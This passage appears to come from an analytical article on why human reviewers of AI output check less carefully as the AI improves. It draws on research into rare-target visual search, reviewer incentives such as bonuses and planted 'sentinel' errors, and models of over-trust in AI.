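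In the alarm example, the condition affects 1% of cases, and only the AI's error rate changes. When a condition is this rare, most alarms are false unless the AI is very accurate, so errors can be common among the alarms even when they are rare overall. For example, an AI that is wrong in 1% of all cases is wrong in half of its alarms.

The same AI is wrong in only ten of the 98,020 cases it clears. A person who rechecks those cases finds the condition in about one in 9,800, while a person who checks the alarms finds it in half of them. To decide whether a check is worthwhile, people need the error rate for the kind of output they are checking, not the average error rate.

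When someone checks an AI's draft for errors, the prevalence of those errors is q. Someone rereading scans that an AI has cleared is looking for a disease, whose prevalence is the AI's error rate among those scans. In both cases, a better AI makes the target rarer. Psychologists have spent two decades studying how a target's rarity affects the people searching for it, mostly in searches that involve no AI.

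### How people search for rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Their volunteers searched pictures somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that after many pictures without a target, people give up each search sooner.

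In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the experiment but let half of the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. The 20 participants looked for a tool among up to 18 everyday objects.

| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction | Missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

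Almost all of the corrections turned a miss into a find. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent" out of habit. They found no significant effect of prevalence when people could correct themselves, but the group had only ten people, so the rise from 4% to 10% could still be real. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) later published *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*.

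People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, but they miss fewer in total. In a thousand of Fleck and Mitroff's pictures, people without the correction key would miss 50 tools at the highest prevalence, 19 at the middle one and 6 at the lowest. The number falls because the tools became 25 times rarer while the share missed only tripled. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, the number missed per thousand pictures falls from 35 to 3. If people missed AI errors the way they missed these targets, a better AI would make the team more accurate, though the team would improve by less than the AI did.

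A reviewer who misses very little to begin with may be an exception. In Fleck and Mitroff's data, each halving of the number of tools added about 4.5 percentage points to the miss rate. At that pace, halving the AI's error rate reduces the number of missed errors only if the reviewer was already missing more than 4.5% of errors. A reviewer who missed 2% of errors when the AI was wrong in 10% of outputs would let through 2 errors per thousand outputs. If the AI were wrong in 5% of outputs, the reviewer would miss 6.5% of errors and let through about 3.3 per thousand.

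*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, reports a logarithmic relationship between how often a target appears and how often people detect it, meaning that detection falls by the same amount each time the target's frequency halves. They used millions of trials from a smartphone game called Airport Scanner, in which players did very badly at finding the rarest items.

### More evidence needed, or less attention paid

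*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether rarity lowers people's sensitivity to targets or shifts their criterion, so that they need more evidence before they report one. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved towards "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity didn't change reliably.

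Fleck and Mitroff's averages fit this closely. As tools became rarer, people without the correction key missed more of them, but their false alarms also fell, from 0.70% to 0.22% to 0.06% of the pictures without a tool. Sensitivity calculated from these averages is 3.7 in all three blocks.

Changing the criterion is partly sensible, since a vague suspicion is more likely to be wrong when targets are rare. The rationally inattentive reviewer also changed criterion when the AI was good.

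The average of 1.8 may be too high. Smaller studies found larger shifts, and Caruso and colleagues could get data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. They think differences between tasks explain the pattern better than selective publication does, and they expect nearly all future studies to find a shift in the same direction.

The shift was also larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Without such feedback the effect sometimes disappears, as Caruso and colleagues describe for experiments with road hazards and with blood cells. People who review AI output seldom learn right away what they missed, so the problem may be smaller for them than experiments with constant feedback suggest.

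In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead broaden their idea of the target as it becomes rarer. A reviewer who did this would start to "correct" answers that were already right, which would add to the term (1 − q)f in the team error rate.

Experience doesn't seem to protect people from the prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. Fleck and Mitroff had doubted that the effect would matter in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan instead of under three seconds on a picture. They cited a 2003 study that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy there. But according to *The message matters*, a paper on computer-aided cancer detection, later work by Evans and colleagues found the effect among expert mammographers in a clinic.

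### Equal effort, more misses

Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues (2026), in *No stone unturned*, tested whether people miss rare targets only because they stop looking sooner, in which case the low-prevalence effect would simply be reduced effort. Their task let them see exactly how thorough people were. Participants turned virtual cubes on a screen to look for a letter T among Ls. A T was present in half of the trials for some participants and in only 10% for others. One experiment had four cubes per trial and 53 people in the final data, and the other had eight cubes and 50 people.

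In both experiments, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. But when no target was present, the group with rare targets spent as long on each trial as the other group, uncovered as many sides of the cubes and turned them no faster. The researchers had expected that group to spend less time, uncover fewer sides and turn the cubes faster. Drury and Chi's inspectors of circuit boards also didn't shorten their searches when faults were rarer.

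This result is some evidence against models in which rarity matters only because it changes effort, but the test compared only two target rates, 50% and 10%. A target that appears in 10% of trials is still common compared with the errors of a good AI. With four cubes, uncovering every side also took only about 20 seconds, so participants could save little time by leaving some sides covered.

People may keep searching after their attention lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets with a prevalence of 10% or 50%, and linked most misses of rare targets to these lapses. A log of how long a reviewer had a document open would not show such a lapse.

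### When rarity and reduced effort combine

These results suggest that the detection curve itself gets worse as errors become rarer. The reviewer then loses accuracy both by checking less and by finding a smaller share of the errors for the same effort.

Suppose that a constant-hazard reviewer, with κ = 5 and L = 600, recognises only a share s of the errors they come across. The unrecognised errors act like errors that no check can find, so while the reviewer is checking at all,

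T = q(1 − s) + κ/L.

The best checking time, κ·ln(qsL/κ), falls as s falls, because each minute of checking catches fewer errors. The share of tools that Fleck and Mitroff's participants found can stand in for s. It was 81% at a prevalence of 10% and 69% at 2%.

| | AI wrong in 10% | AI wrong in 2%, s still 81% | AI wrong in 2%, s falls to 69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best checking time | 11.4 min | 3.3 min | 2.5 min |
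| Errors left per 1,000 outputs | 27.3 | 12.1 | 14.5 |

If the reviewer had kept checking for 11.4 minutes and recognising 81% of errors, the better AI would have reduced errors to 5.5 per thousand. The shorter check raises that to 12.1, and weaker recognition raises it further to 14.5. Most of this increase comes from the shorter check, and the team is still more accurate than it was with the worse AI.

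If rarity slows the reviewer instead of limiting what they recognise, the team gets worse, because T is then κ/L. If the average time needed to find an error rises from 5 minutes to 6 as errors become rarer, the team error rate rises from 0.83% to 1%. The evidence on criterion shifts fits weaker recognition better than a slower search, so the milder outcome is more likely.

Adding more reviewers helps only if most of them would find the error. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes people who labelled images in which the target was rare or common. Combining several people's judgments usually reduced both misses and false alarms. But in one condition with a prevalence of 10%, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and combining their judgments didn't reduce the miss rate. Majority voting explains this result. If seven people each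 have an independent 55% chance of missing an error, the majority will miss it 61% of the time.

Another remedy is to make targets less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tests adding known targets so that people expect to find more. For a reviewer of AI output, these would be planted errors, which raise the error rate the reviewer faces without making the AI less accurate. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, by Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), tried exaggerated feedback about misses in a simulated mammogram search. According to Caruso and colleagues, the feedback overcorrected, and people became too ready to report a cancer.

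### Rare targets with a computer's help

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), participants searched mammograms with computer cues that marked suspicious areas. Earlier work had found that people did better with correct cues and worse with incorrect ones. Kunar found that people missed fewer cancers overall, with no more false alarms, when they searched the image before seeing the cues than when the cues appeared with the image. When the cues were optional, few people asked for them. *The message matters* found that changing a computer's yes-or-no recommendation message also affects how many rare cancers people detect.

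Both papers compare ways of presenting the aid's advice. Testing whether a better aid makes people search less well would require varying the aid's accuracy while keeping the presentation the same.

Lijo's 2026 experiment with an AI reviewer comes closer, because it varied the error rate that the reviewer expected. In one part, 30% of the drafts were wrong, but some reviewers' instructions gave the rate as 3%. Those reviewers looked up fewer lines. Yet in all 20 cases where a reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Expecting errors to be rare reduced the reviewers' effort but apparently not what they found with a given effort. The reverse happened to the people turning cubes. The evidence is thin, because only eight of the 20 corrections came from reviewers given the 3% rate. Comparing a figure with a filing also leaves little room for a change of criterion,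 since the two numbers either match or they don't.

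## Reviewers who bear only part of the loss

A less accurate team can still be better overall, because the time saved on checks can outweigh the loss from the extra errors. A reviewer who bears that whole loss has good reason to weigh the two correctly. One who bears only a tenth of it stops checking while the AI still makes far too many mistakes to justify skipping the checks.

### When lower accuracy is not a loss

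Suppose a reviewer knows the AI's true error rate and bears the whole loss from missed errors. The AI then improves, and its remaining errors are no harder to find than before. If the reviewer kept checking in the same way, the checks would take the same time and catch the same share of a smaller number of errors, so the reviewer's total loss from checking time and missed errors would fall. The reviewer would check less only if that reduced the total further.

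In symbols, the reviewer's smallest possible loss per output is

V(q) = min over e of [qL(1 − d(e)) + c(e)].

For a small change in the AI's error rate, the slope of V is

dV/dq = L(1 − d),

as if the reviewer's effort had stayed fixed. Economists call this the envelope theorem. A small change in effort makes no difference to V, because at the best stopping point another minute of checking saves exactly as much as it costs. Since L(1 − d) is never negative, V never rises as the AI improves. As in the earlier examples, it doesn't jump where the reviewer suddenly stops checking.

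The slow-start reviewer from earlier, who loses 600 minutes to each missed error, shows how large the gain can be. When the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, the reviewer spends 19.6 minutes checking each output and loses an average of 2.5 minutes per output to missed errors. When the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, the reviewer doesn't check and loses an average of 12 minutes per output. The team makes almost five times as many errors, but the reviewer saves 19.6 minutes of checking per output and loses only 9.5 more minutes to errors.

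The argument fails if the remaining errors are harder to find. In the earlier example, where the AI's error rate fell from 20% to 15% and the average time to find an error rose from 5 minutes to 10, the reviewer's total loss rose from 21 minutes to 32. The argument also fails if the reviewer misjudges the AI. Finally, it requires L to include everybody's losses, which L seldom does. For example, a missed tumour harms the patient much more than the radiologist.

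### When an error costs the organisation more

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and always catches an error. When an error gets through, the reviewer loses 200 minutes and the organisation as a whole loses 2,000, including the reviewer's 200. The reviewer stops checking when the AI's error rate falls below 10/200, or 5%. For the organisation, checking is worthwhile until the rate falls below 10/2,000, or 0.5%.

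| AI error rate | Reviewer's choice | Reviewer's loss per output | Organisation's loss per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | check | 10 min | 10 min |
| 5.1% | check | 10 min | 10 min |
| 4.9% | accept | 9.8 min | 98 min |
| 2% | accept | 4 min | 40 min |
| 0.5% | accept | 1 min | 10 min |
| 0.1% | accept | 0.2 min | 2 min |

When the reviewer stops checking, the organisation's loss jumps from 10 minutes to almost 100. The AI's error rate then has to fall by a factor of ten before the loss is back to 10 minutes. In general, if the organisation loses k times as much from an error as the reviewer does, its loss jumps by a factor of k at the reviewer's threshold, and the AI's error rate has to fall by the same factor to bring the loss back down.

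The organisation's loss per output is the reviewer's own loss plus the part of the damage that the reviewer ignores:

V(q) + (k − 1)L·T.

The first term falls as the AI improves, so a better AI can harm the organisation only if the team error rate T rises enough to outweigh the reviewer's gain. When the slow-start reviewer's AI improves from an error rate of 20% to 5%, T rises from 0.42% to 0.56%. This leaves the organisation worse off only if it loses at least about six times as much from an error as the reviewer does. If it loses ten times as much, its loss per output rises from 45 to 49 minutes, and then to 120 minutes when the AI's error rate reaches 2% and the reviewer stops checking.

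A constant-hazard reviewer also checks less than the organisation would like, but this does not make a better AI harmful. If the organisation loses ten times as much from each error as the reviewer does, it would want a tenth as many team errors. The team error rate stays flat while this reviewer is checking, so every improvement in the AI still helps the organisation by saving checking time.

### By hand, checked or unchecked

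Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi built their model around this conflict of interest. A worker can do a task by hand (manual work), delegate it to an AI and verify the result (verified delegation), or delegate it without verifying (pure delegation). The worker picks the option that is best for them, and that choice determines the institution's outcome.

In the numerical example, the worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure, a difference of 14 points. The institution gains 14 points from a success and loses 12 from a failure, a difference of 26. The institution also bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort, for instance through pay.

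The worker succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand, and the AI succeeds at 65%. Delegating a task without checking the result therefore loses the worker an expected 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 points. A worker who can't check the AI's work is better off delegating if doing the task by hand takes more than 1.4 points of effort. When the AI's success rate rises to 70%, this threshold drops to 0.7 points, and those whose effort is between 0.7 and 1.4 points switch from working by hand to delegating everything unchecked.

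The table applies the paper's formulas to three workers. The middle worker catches 24% of the better AI's errors, and catching more would not be worth the effort to this worker.

| Worker | With the 65% AI | Institution's utility | With the 70% AI | Institution's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort by hand 1, can't verify | by hand, 75% succeed | 7.2 | unchecked, 70% succeed | 6.2 |
| Effort by hand 1, verifies fairly well | by hand, 75% succeed | 7.2 | checked, 75.3% succeed | 7.4 |
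| Effort by hand 2.5, can't verify | unchecked, 65% succeed | 4.9 | unchecked, 70% succeed | 6.2 |

The worker in the top row saves 1 point of effort and loses 0.7 points through extra failures, for a net gain of 0.3. The institution loses 1.3 points from the same failures and gets back only 0.3 from the effort saved. Nobody in the example overrates the AI or misjudges their own interests.

As the AI's success rate rises gradually, this worker switches at 67.9%, and the institution's utility drops from 7.2 to 5.6. Utility returns to 7.2 when the success rate reaches 73.8%. The institution would be better off if the success rate stayed below this range or jumped past it.

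The switch is sudden because the worker's payoff is linear in the share of tasks delegated. Huang and colleagues also added a cost that grows with the square of that share. Some workers then delegated only part of their work and the switch became gradual, but workers still delegated more than was good for the institution.

Getting better at verifying can lower the institution's utility for the same reason. With the 65% AI, a worker whose effort by hand is 1 starts to delegate once their verification ability passes about 0.35 on the paper's scale. Just past that point, the worker succeeds at 74.3% of tasks instead of 75%, and the institution's utility falls from 7.2 to about 7.05. The loss is small, and more training soon reverses it.

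One remedy is to give the worker more of the reward for success. Suppose the institution passes on one of its points to a worker who can't verify and whose effort by hand is 1.45. The worker then switches from delegating to the 65% AI to working by hand, and the institution's utility rises from 4.9 to 6.3. But if the worker would have worked by hand anyway, the institution gives the worker more for the same work and loses 0.75. Huang and colleagues found that a direct reward for verifying also reduced the harm, but it only works if the institution can observe how much a worker verifies.

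To show how real data could set the model's values, the paper uses the records of a clinician who read 38 cases with and without an AI's predictions. A reading counted as right only if all 14 diagnoses matched the experts'. Alone, the clinician was right in 17 cases and the AI in 14. With the AI, the clinician was right in 15 and spent about a third less time per case. A poor verifier in the model would behave much like this. But a difference of two cases could easily be due to chance, and the paper presents the exercise as an illustration, not a test.

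### Paying for correct outputs

Most organisations can't see how hard a reviewer looks, but they can often find out later whether an output was right. Suppose an organisation pays a bonus B for every correct output. A reviewer who makes a sure check, at an effort cost of C, earns B − C. One who accepts everything earns the bonus whenever the AI is right, which gives an average of (1 − q)B. The check is worthwhile only if

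B ≥ C/q.

The bonus has to be 10C when the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, 100C when it is wrong in 1%, and 1,000C when it is wrong in 0.1%. If a check takes 10 minutes, 1,000C is 10,000 minutes' pay, or about four weeks' full-time pay, for each output.

Bastani and Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they conclude that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, even where a human and an AI together would produce the best results. Cachon says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that anything that makes inspection faster or easier helps with this. In the formula, halving C halves the bonus.

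The bonus has to be so large because most of it rewards the reviewer for the AI's work. With an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who never looks at an output still collects the bonus 99.9% of the time. Fines would avoid this. If the organisation paid C for each output and fined the reviewer C/q for each missed error, a reviewer who checked everything would never pay a fine, and the organisation would spend only C per output. But few people would accept, or could pay, a fine of four weeks' wages for one missed error. Economists call this limit on what a worker can lose limited liability, and the paradox depends on it.

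Checking only a sample of the outputs doesn't reduce the total paid in bonuses either. If the organisation checks a random tenth of them and pays only for those, each bonus has to be ten times as large to give reviewers the same incentive.

### When a less reliable AI is worth more

An organisation that has to pay C/q for a check may prefer not to have one. Suppose again that a check takes 10 minutes and an error costs the organisation 2,000, but that the reviewer now bears this loss only through the bonus. A check then costs the organisation 10/q minutes per output, and accepting everything costs it 2,000q.

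| AI error rate | Bonus needed per output | Expected loss without a reviewer | Organisation's choice | Team error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 min | 400 min | pay for checks | 0 |
| 10% | 100 min | 200 min | pay for checks | 0 |
| 5% | 200 min | 100 min | no reviewer | 5% |
| 1% | 1,000 min | 20 min | no reviewer | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 min | 2 min | no reviewer | 0.1% |

The two costs are equal at an AI error rate of 7.1%. As the AI improves towards that point, the organisation's cost rises from 50 minutes per output to 141. The organisation then drops the reviewer, the team error rate jumps from 0 to 7.1%, and further improvements in the AI reduce the cost. An organisation whose AI is wrong in 20% of cases would therefore turn down one that was wrong in 5%, because its cost would double. It would accept one that was wrong in 1% and do without a reviewer.

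These choices match the three responses Wharton lists for rational leaders: delay adopting a better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI. The example leaves out the work of correcting the errors the reviewer finds. Including it would make the 20% AI less attractive.

Until the organisation drops the reviewer, no additional resources are lost, because the check still takes 10 minutes of effort and the rest of the bonus is profit for the reviewer. Just before the switch, that profit is worth 131 minutes' pay per check. Afterwards, the organisation is as well off as before, but the reviewer has lost the profit. The combined loss to the organisation and the reviewer therefore jumps from 10 minutes per output to 141.

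The employer in Athey and colleagues' model, who pays no bonus, may also want a less reliable AI. This depends on how closely the worker's interests match the employer's. Suppose the AI makes the final choice whenever it finds the employer's favourite project, and the worker's favourite is worth 80% as much to the employer. With the simple effort cost in their example, the AI has to succeed 75% of the time before it is better than no AI. If the worker's favourite is worth only half as much, every improvement in the AI helps, because the employer loses less when the worker stops trying.

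They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which the employer deliberately biases towards projects that the worker dislikes. A worker who has the final say then works harder to avoid having to rely on its advice. Few employers are likely to do this on purpose, but the example shows that the incentive to work depends on which mistakes the AI makes as well as how many.

An organisation can pay much less for checks if it knows where the errors are likely to be. Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, but all of its errors fall in a known tenth of the outputs, where it is wrong 10% of the time. The organisation then needs to pay a bonus of 10C on each output in that tenth, which averages C across all outputs. If the same errors could be anywhere, it would have to pay 100C on every output.

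### Paying for a clean record

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, examined how far payment rules other than a fixed bonus for each correct output could reduce the expense. In their model, reviewers can choose any level of effort, and d rises with effort at a decreasing rate. If pay is linear in the number of correct outputs and the reviewer is risk-neutral, average pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/q to keep effort above a given level. Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case.

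Yin and colleagues derive a weaker bound for any payment rule that depends only on whether outputs are right. If the reviewer is indifferent to risk, average pay must grow at least in proportion to log(1/q). As the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, this general bound rises threefold, while the linear bound rises a hundredfold. Under both bounds, the pay needed grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

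The proof of the general bound requires a single payment rule to work at every AI error rate. An organisation that knows the current rate could change its rule as the AI improves, and basing the bonus on a long record would then greatly reduce the payment needed. Suppose the organisation pays a bonus only if all of a reviewer's last 1,000 outputs are right. When the AI is wrong in 0.1% of cases, a reviewer who accepts everything has a 37% chance of a clean record, while one who checks every output without error is certain to have one. Checking only some outputs is never better for the reviewer than the better of these two options. To make 1,000 checks worthwhile, the bonus has to be 1,000C/0.63, or about 1.6C per output, compared with 1,000C per output under the simple scheme.

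Under this scheme, the organisation has to find out whether any of the 1,000 outputs is wrong, and each record has to cover more outputs as errors become rarer. If each check takes 10 minutes, one missed error would cost the reviewer more than six weeks' pay. Even careful reviewers miss some errors, so they would want extra pay for taking that risk. But the example suggests that the paradox is less severe for employees with long, well-documented records than for people paid by the item.

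### Paying for planted errors

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers to find errors that the organisation has planted. The organisation replaces a randomly chosen share ρ of the AI's outputs with ones it knows to be wrong, and pays the reviewer a bonus b for each one they correct. Yin and colleagues call the tasks with planted errors sentinel tasks.

If a check always catches the error, the reviewer's expected bonus for checking an output is ρb, so checking is worthwhile if b is at least C/ρ. If 2% of the outputs are planted errors and a check takes 10 minutes, b has to be 500 minutes' pay. The reviewer earns it on one output in fifty, so the bonus averages 10 minutes' pay per output. This average doesn't depend on the AI's error rate, because a reviewer who accepts everything earns no bonus.

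Ignoring the expense of planting errors, the organisation in the earlier example can now buy a check for 10 minutes' pay. It should therefore keep the reviewer until the AI's error rate falls below 0.5%, rather than below 7.1%. Between those rates, the team makes no errors, whereas without the checks it would make all of the AI's errors.

When effort can vary, the reviewer stops where

ρ·b·d'(e) = c'(e),

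if they value each extra unit of pay equally. Again q doesn't appear. In the paper's simplest case, where d = e and the cost of effort is e²/2, the reviewer's best effort is ρb. For example, planting errors in 5% of outputs and paying 16 for each correction would make the reviewer catch 80% of errors however good the AI is. The team error rate would then be 0.2q and would fall in proportion to the AI's.

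The scheme works only if reviewers can't reliably tell planted errors from ordinary outputs. If they always could, they would check only the planted ones. If they sometimes can, their effort on an ordinary output depends on how likely they think it is to be planted. In the example with a 2% planting rate, a reviewer who thought an ordinary output had a 1% chance of being planted would expect only 5 minutes' pay for a 10-minute check, so they wouldn't make the check unless the organisation doubled the bonus.

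Yin and colleagues suggest using the AI's own past mistakes that people have since corrected, because these look natural. Deliberately altering good outputs is easier on a large scale but may leave a recognisable pattern. As the AI improves, suitable past mistakes could become harder to find, because a better AI makes fewer of them and an older system's mistakes may no longer resemble its successor's.

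The organisation also needs to control what the reviewer sees and to have some idea of how reviewers respond to pay. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations where annotators labelled data for statistical estimates. It cost about 80% less than the alternatives to reach a given precision with survey data, and about 70% less with protein data. It still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives when the simulated annotators responded to pay only a quarter to three quarters as strongly as the organisation assumed. The annotators were programmed to follow the model, so the savings are weak evidence of how real people would respond.

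### When the careless version becomes easier

The same problem arises in jobs that don't involve checking an AI's output. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, examine a worker who can do a job carefully, which always gives a good result, or with minimal effort, which sometimes fails. If careful work takes C more effort and minimal effort fails with probability q, the pay for a good result must again be at least C/q.

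Their AI changes C instead of q. It reduces the effort needed for both versions of the job, but more so for the minimal one. For example, a chatbot can write an acceptable draft in seconds, but the worker still has to verify the facts. The gap in effort between the two versions widens, so rewarding careful work becomes more expensive. Fahn and colleagues note that an AI that made minimal effort more likely to succeed would have very similar effects and would also directly increase output.

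Suppose a good result is worth 200 to the firm and minimal effort fails 20% of the time. Careful work takes 30 units of effort and minimal work takes 20, so the firm has to pay 10/0.2 = 50 for careful work. An AI then reduces the effort to 25 for careful work and 5 for minimal work. The gap grows from 10 to 20, so the necessary pay doubles to 100. If the worker could gain 10 elsewhere, the firm's options are as follows.

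| | Careful work before AI | Careful work with AI | Minimal work with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good result | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Average pay | 50 | 100 | 15 |
| Worker's gain after effort | 20 | 75 | 10 |
| Firm's profit | 150 | 100 | 145 |
| Total gain | 170 | 175 | 155 |

With the AI, careful work would create the most value, but the firm earns more by accepting minimal work. Even so, its profit falls from 150 without the AI to 145 with it, and the worker's gain falls from 20 to 10.

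The firm might then want to ban the AI, but it often can't. Fahn and colleagues point out that workers can use chatbots secretly, and that a worker always benefits from doing so if the pay scheme stays the same. In the example, a worker who still gets 50 for a good result gains 35 by using the AI and putting in minimal effort, compared with 20 before. They cite a survey in which only about 40% of firms bought official subscriptions to language models, while employees in more than 90% of firms already used their own AI tools.

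*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) shows that a better AI can instead raise pay. It makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay more to make the worker try. The two results are compatible because a worker's profit from careful work rises as the AI improves, for as long as the employer still wants careful work, and disappears when the employer stops asking for it.

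When a firm switches to minimal work depends partly on what the worker could earn elsewhere. If the worker has good alternatives, the firm has to pay a decent wage even for minimal work, so it saves less by switching. In the example, the firm would keep paying for careful work if the worker could gain more than 55 elsewhere. Fahn and colleagues therefore argue that better unemployment benefits, or a labour market with more good alternatives, could help to preserve careful work. They also warn of a feedback effect in which lower profits lead firms to create fewer jobs, which worsens workers' alternatives and leads still more firms to settle for minimal work.

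## Reviewers who misjudge the AI

The reviewers in the earlier models mostly knew the AI's true error rate. Real reviewers have to estimate it, and their estimate determines how long they check. *Over-trust* means believing the AI's error rate is lower than it is. An over-trusting reviewer checks less than they would want to if they knew the true rate. A better AI can therefore leave them worse off, which can't happen to a reviewer who knows the true rate if the errors stay equally easy to find. However, over-trust itself usually makes a better AI harmful only if it grows as the AI improves.

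### Over-trust that stays the same

Let q̂ be the reviewer's estimate of the AI's error rate, and let m = q/q̂. If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases and the reviewer thinks it is wrong in 2%, m is 10. Lijo works out the consequences of this misjudgment for the constant-hazard reviewer, who takes κ minutes on average to find an error and has a checking threshold of q† = κ/L.

This reviewer checks for κ·ln(q̂/q†) minutes, which is κ·ln m minutes less than they should. Those minutes would have reduced the chance of missing an error by a factor of m, so m times as many errors get through:

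T = m·q†.

The extra errors amount to (m − 1)q† per output, and each one loses L minutes. Since q†L equals κ, they lose κ(m − 1) minutes in total. Subtracting the checking time saved gives a net loss per output of

κ(m − 1 − ln m).

The loss is 6.7κ if the reviewer thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are, but 1.4κ if they think errors are ten times as common (m = 1/10). Lijo concludes that people who can't judge an AI accurately should trust it too little rather than too much.

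However, the two figures apply to different ranges of the AI's error rate. The first requires an error rate above 10q†. Below that, the over-trusting reviewer doesn't check at all, and the loss is smaller. The second requires an error rate above q† but no higher than 10%, because beyond that the reviewer would have to believe in an error rate of more than 100%. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes and q† is 0.85%, so both figures hold only when the AI is wrong in 8.5% to 10% of cases. The table gives the loss in minutes per output.

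| AI error rate | Reviewer thinks errors are ten times rarer | Reviewer thinks errors are ten times as common |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.5 | 7.0 |
| 5% | 15.6 | 7.0 |
| 3% | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| 2% | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 6.4 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.7 |

Distrust is the worse mistake when the AI's error rate is below about 3%. The over-trusting reviewer lets every error through, but there are few of them, while the distrustful reviewer keeps checking.

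If m stays at 10, the team error rate is 8.5% as long as the reviewer checks. Once the reviewer stops checking, it falls along with the AI's error rate. This reviewer lets through up to ten times as many errors as a well-informed one would, but improving the AI never increases the number of errors.

### Trust that grows faster than accuracy

Since m is q/q̂, the constant-hazard result can also be written as

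T = q†·q/q̂.

A better AI therefore makes this team less accurate if the reviewer's estimate of the AI's error rate falls by a larger factor than the true rate. Suppose the AI's error rate halves from 20% to 10%, and the reviewer, who correctly estimated 20% before, now estimates 2%. The team's error rate rises from 0.85% to 4.2%. If the reviewer had estimated 10%, the team's error rate would have stayed at 0.85%.

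The detection curve determines how much faster trust has to grow than accuracy before the team gets worse. With the curve that Huang and colleagues mostly use, d = 1 − 1/(1 + αe), reviewers find little in the last minutes of a check, so cutting those minutes does less harm. The team error rate is then q/√(αLq̂). If the AI's error rate halves, the believed rate has to fall to less than a quarter of its old value before the team gets worse. With a slow-start curve, a better AI makes the team less accurate even when beliefs are correct, so the team can get worse even if trust lags somewhat behind accuracy.

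A fixed amount of over-trust does matter when the reviewer can only check an output completely or not at all. Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and catches every error, and a missed error wastes 60 minutes. A well-informed reviewer stops checking when the AI's error rate falls below 5%. The team's error rate then jumps from 0 to 5%, but the average time lost per output stays at 3 minutes. A reviewer who thinks errors are three times rarer than they are stops at 15%, so the team's error rate jumps from 0 to 15% and the average loss rises from 3 minutes per output to 9.

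### More projects or better ones

In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang model a worker whose over-trust does grow. The worker has H hours and divides them between doing each project well and doing more projects. A project takes a set-up time t₀, then the AI attempts it, and then the worker spends e on review. The AI fails with probability

q = exp(−αs),

where s is its scale (the logarithm of its size or computing power) and α measures how well scale translates into ability. The form comes from scaling laws, the observation that AI systems' errors fall by a roughly predictable factor each time the systems grow by a given factor. The worker repairs a failed attempt with probability 1 − exp(−e), so the expected number of successful projects is

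(1 − q·exp(−e)) · H/(e + t₀).

Workers can see which AI they have, so they know s, but they may misjudge α. If they think α is γ times its true value, they believe the AI's error rate is q to the power γ instead of q. With γ = 2, an AI that fails 60% of the time seems to fail 36% of the time, and one that fails 10% of the time seems to fail 1% of the time. Between these two AIs, the over-trust factor m rises from 1.7 to 10. Describing the mistake this way assumes that trust grows faster than accuracy.

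Qi and Wang prove three main results. When workers estimate α correctly, the number of successful projects never falls as the AI's scale increases. If workers overestimate α by enough, the number rises at first, then falls over a range, and its lowest point is below what they would achieve without AI. If they underestimate α, the number still rises with scale but stays at or below what a well-informed worker would achieve.

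For example, suppose the worker has 10,000 minutes, about a month's work. Setting up a project takes 40 minutes, and repairing a failed attempt takes 10 minutes on average. Each entry shows the number of successful projects and the share of projects that fail.

| AI fails | Correct beliefs | Overestimates α (γ = 2) | Underestimates α (γ = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 144, 14% | 144, 14% | 144, 14% |
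| 80% | 150, 15% | 149, 19% | 150, 13% |
| 60% | 158, 16% | 150, 29% | 157, 12% |
| 45% | 167, 17% | 139, 44% | 164, 10% |
| 20% | 200, 20% | 200, 20% | 186, 7% |
| 10% | 225, 10% | 225, 10% | 207, 6% |

When the AI fails 45% of the time, the over-trusting worker thinks it fails 20% of the time and hardly reviews anything. They finish 249 projects instead of 200, but 110 of them fail.

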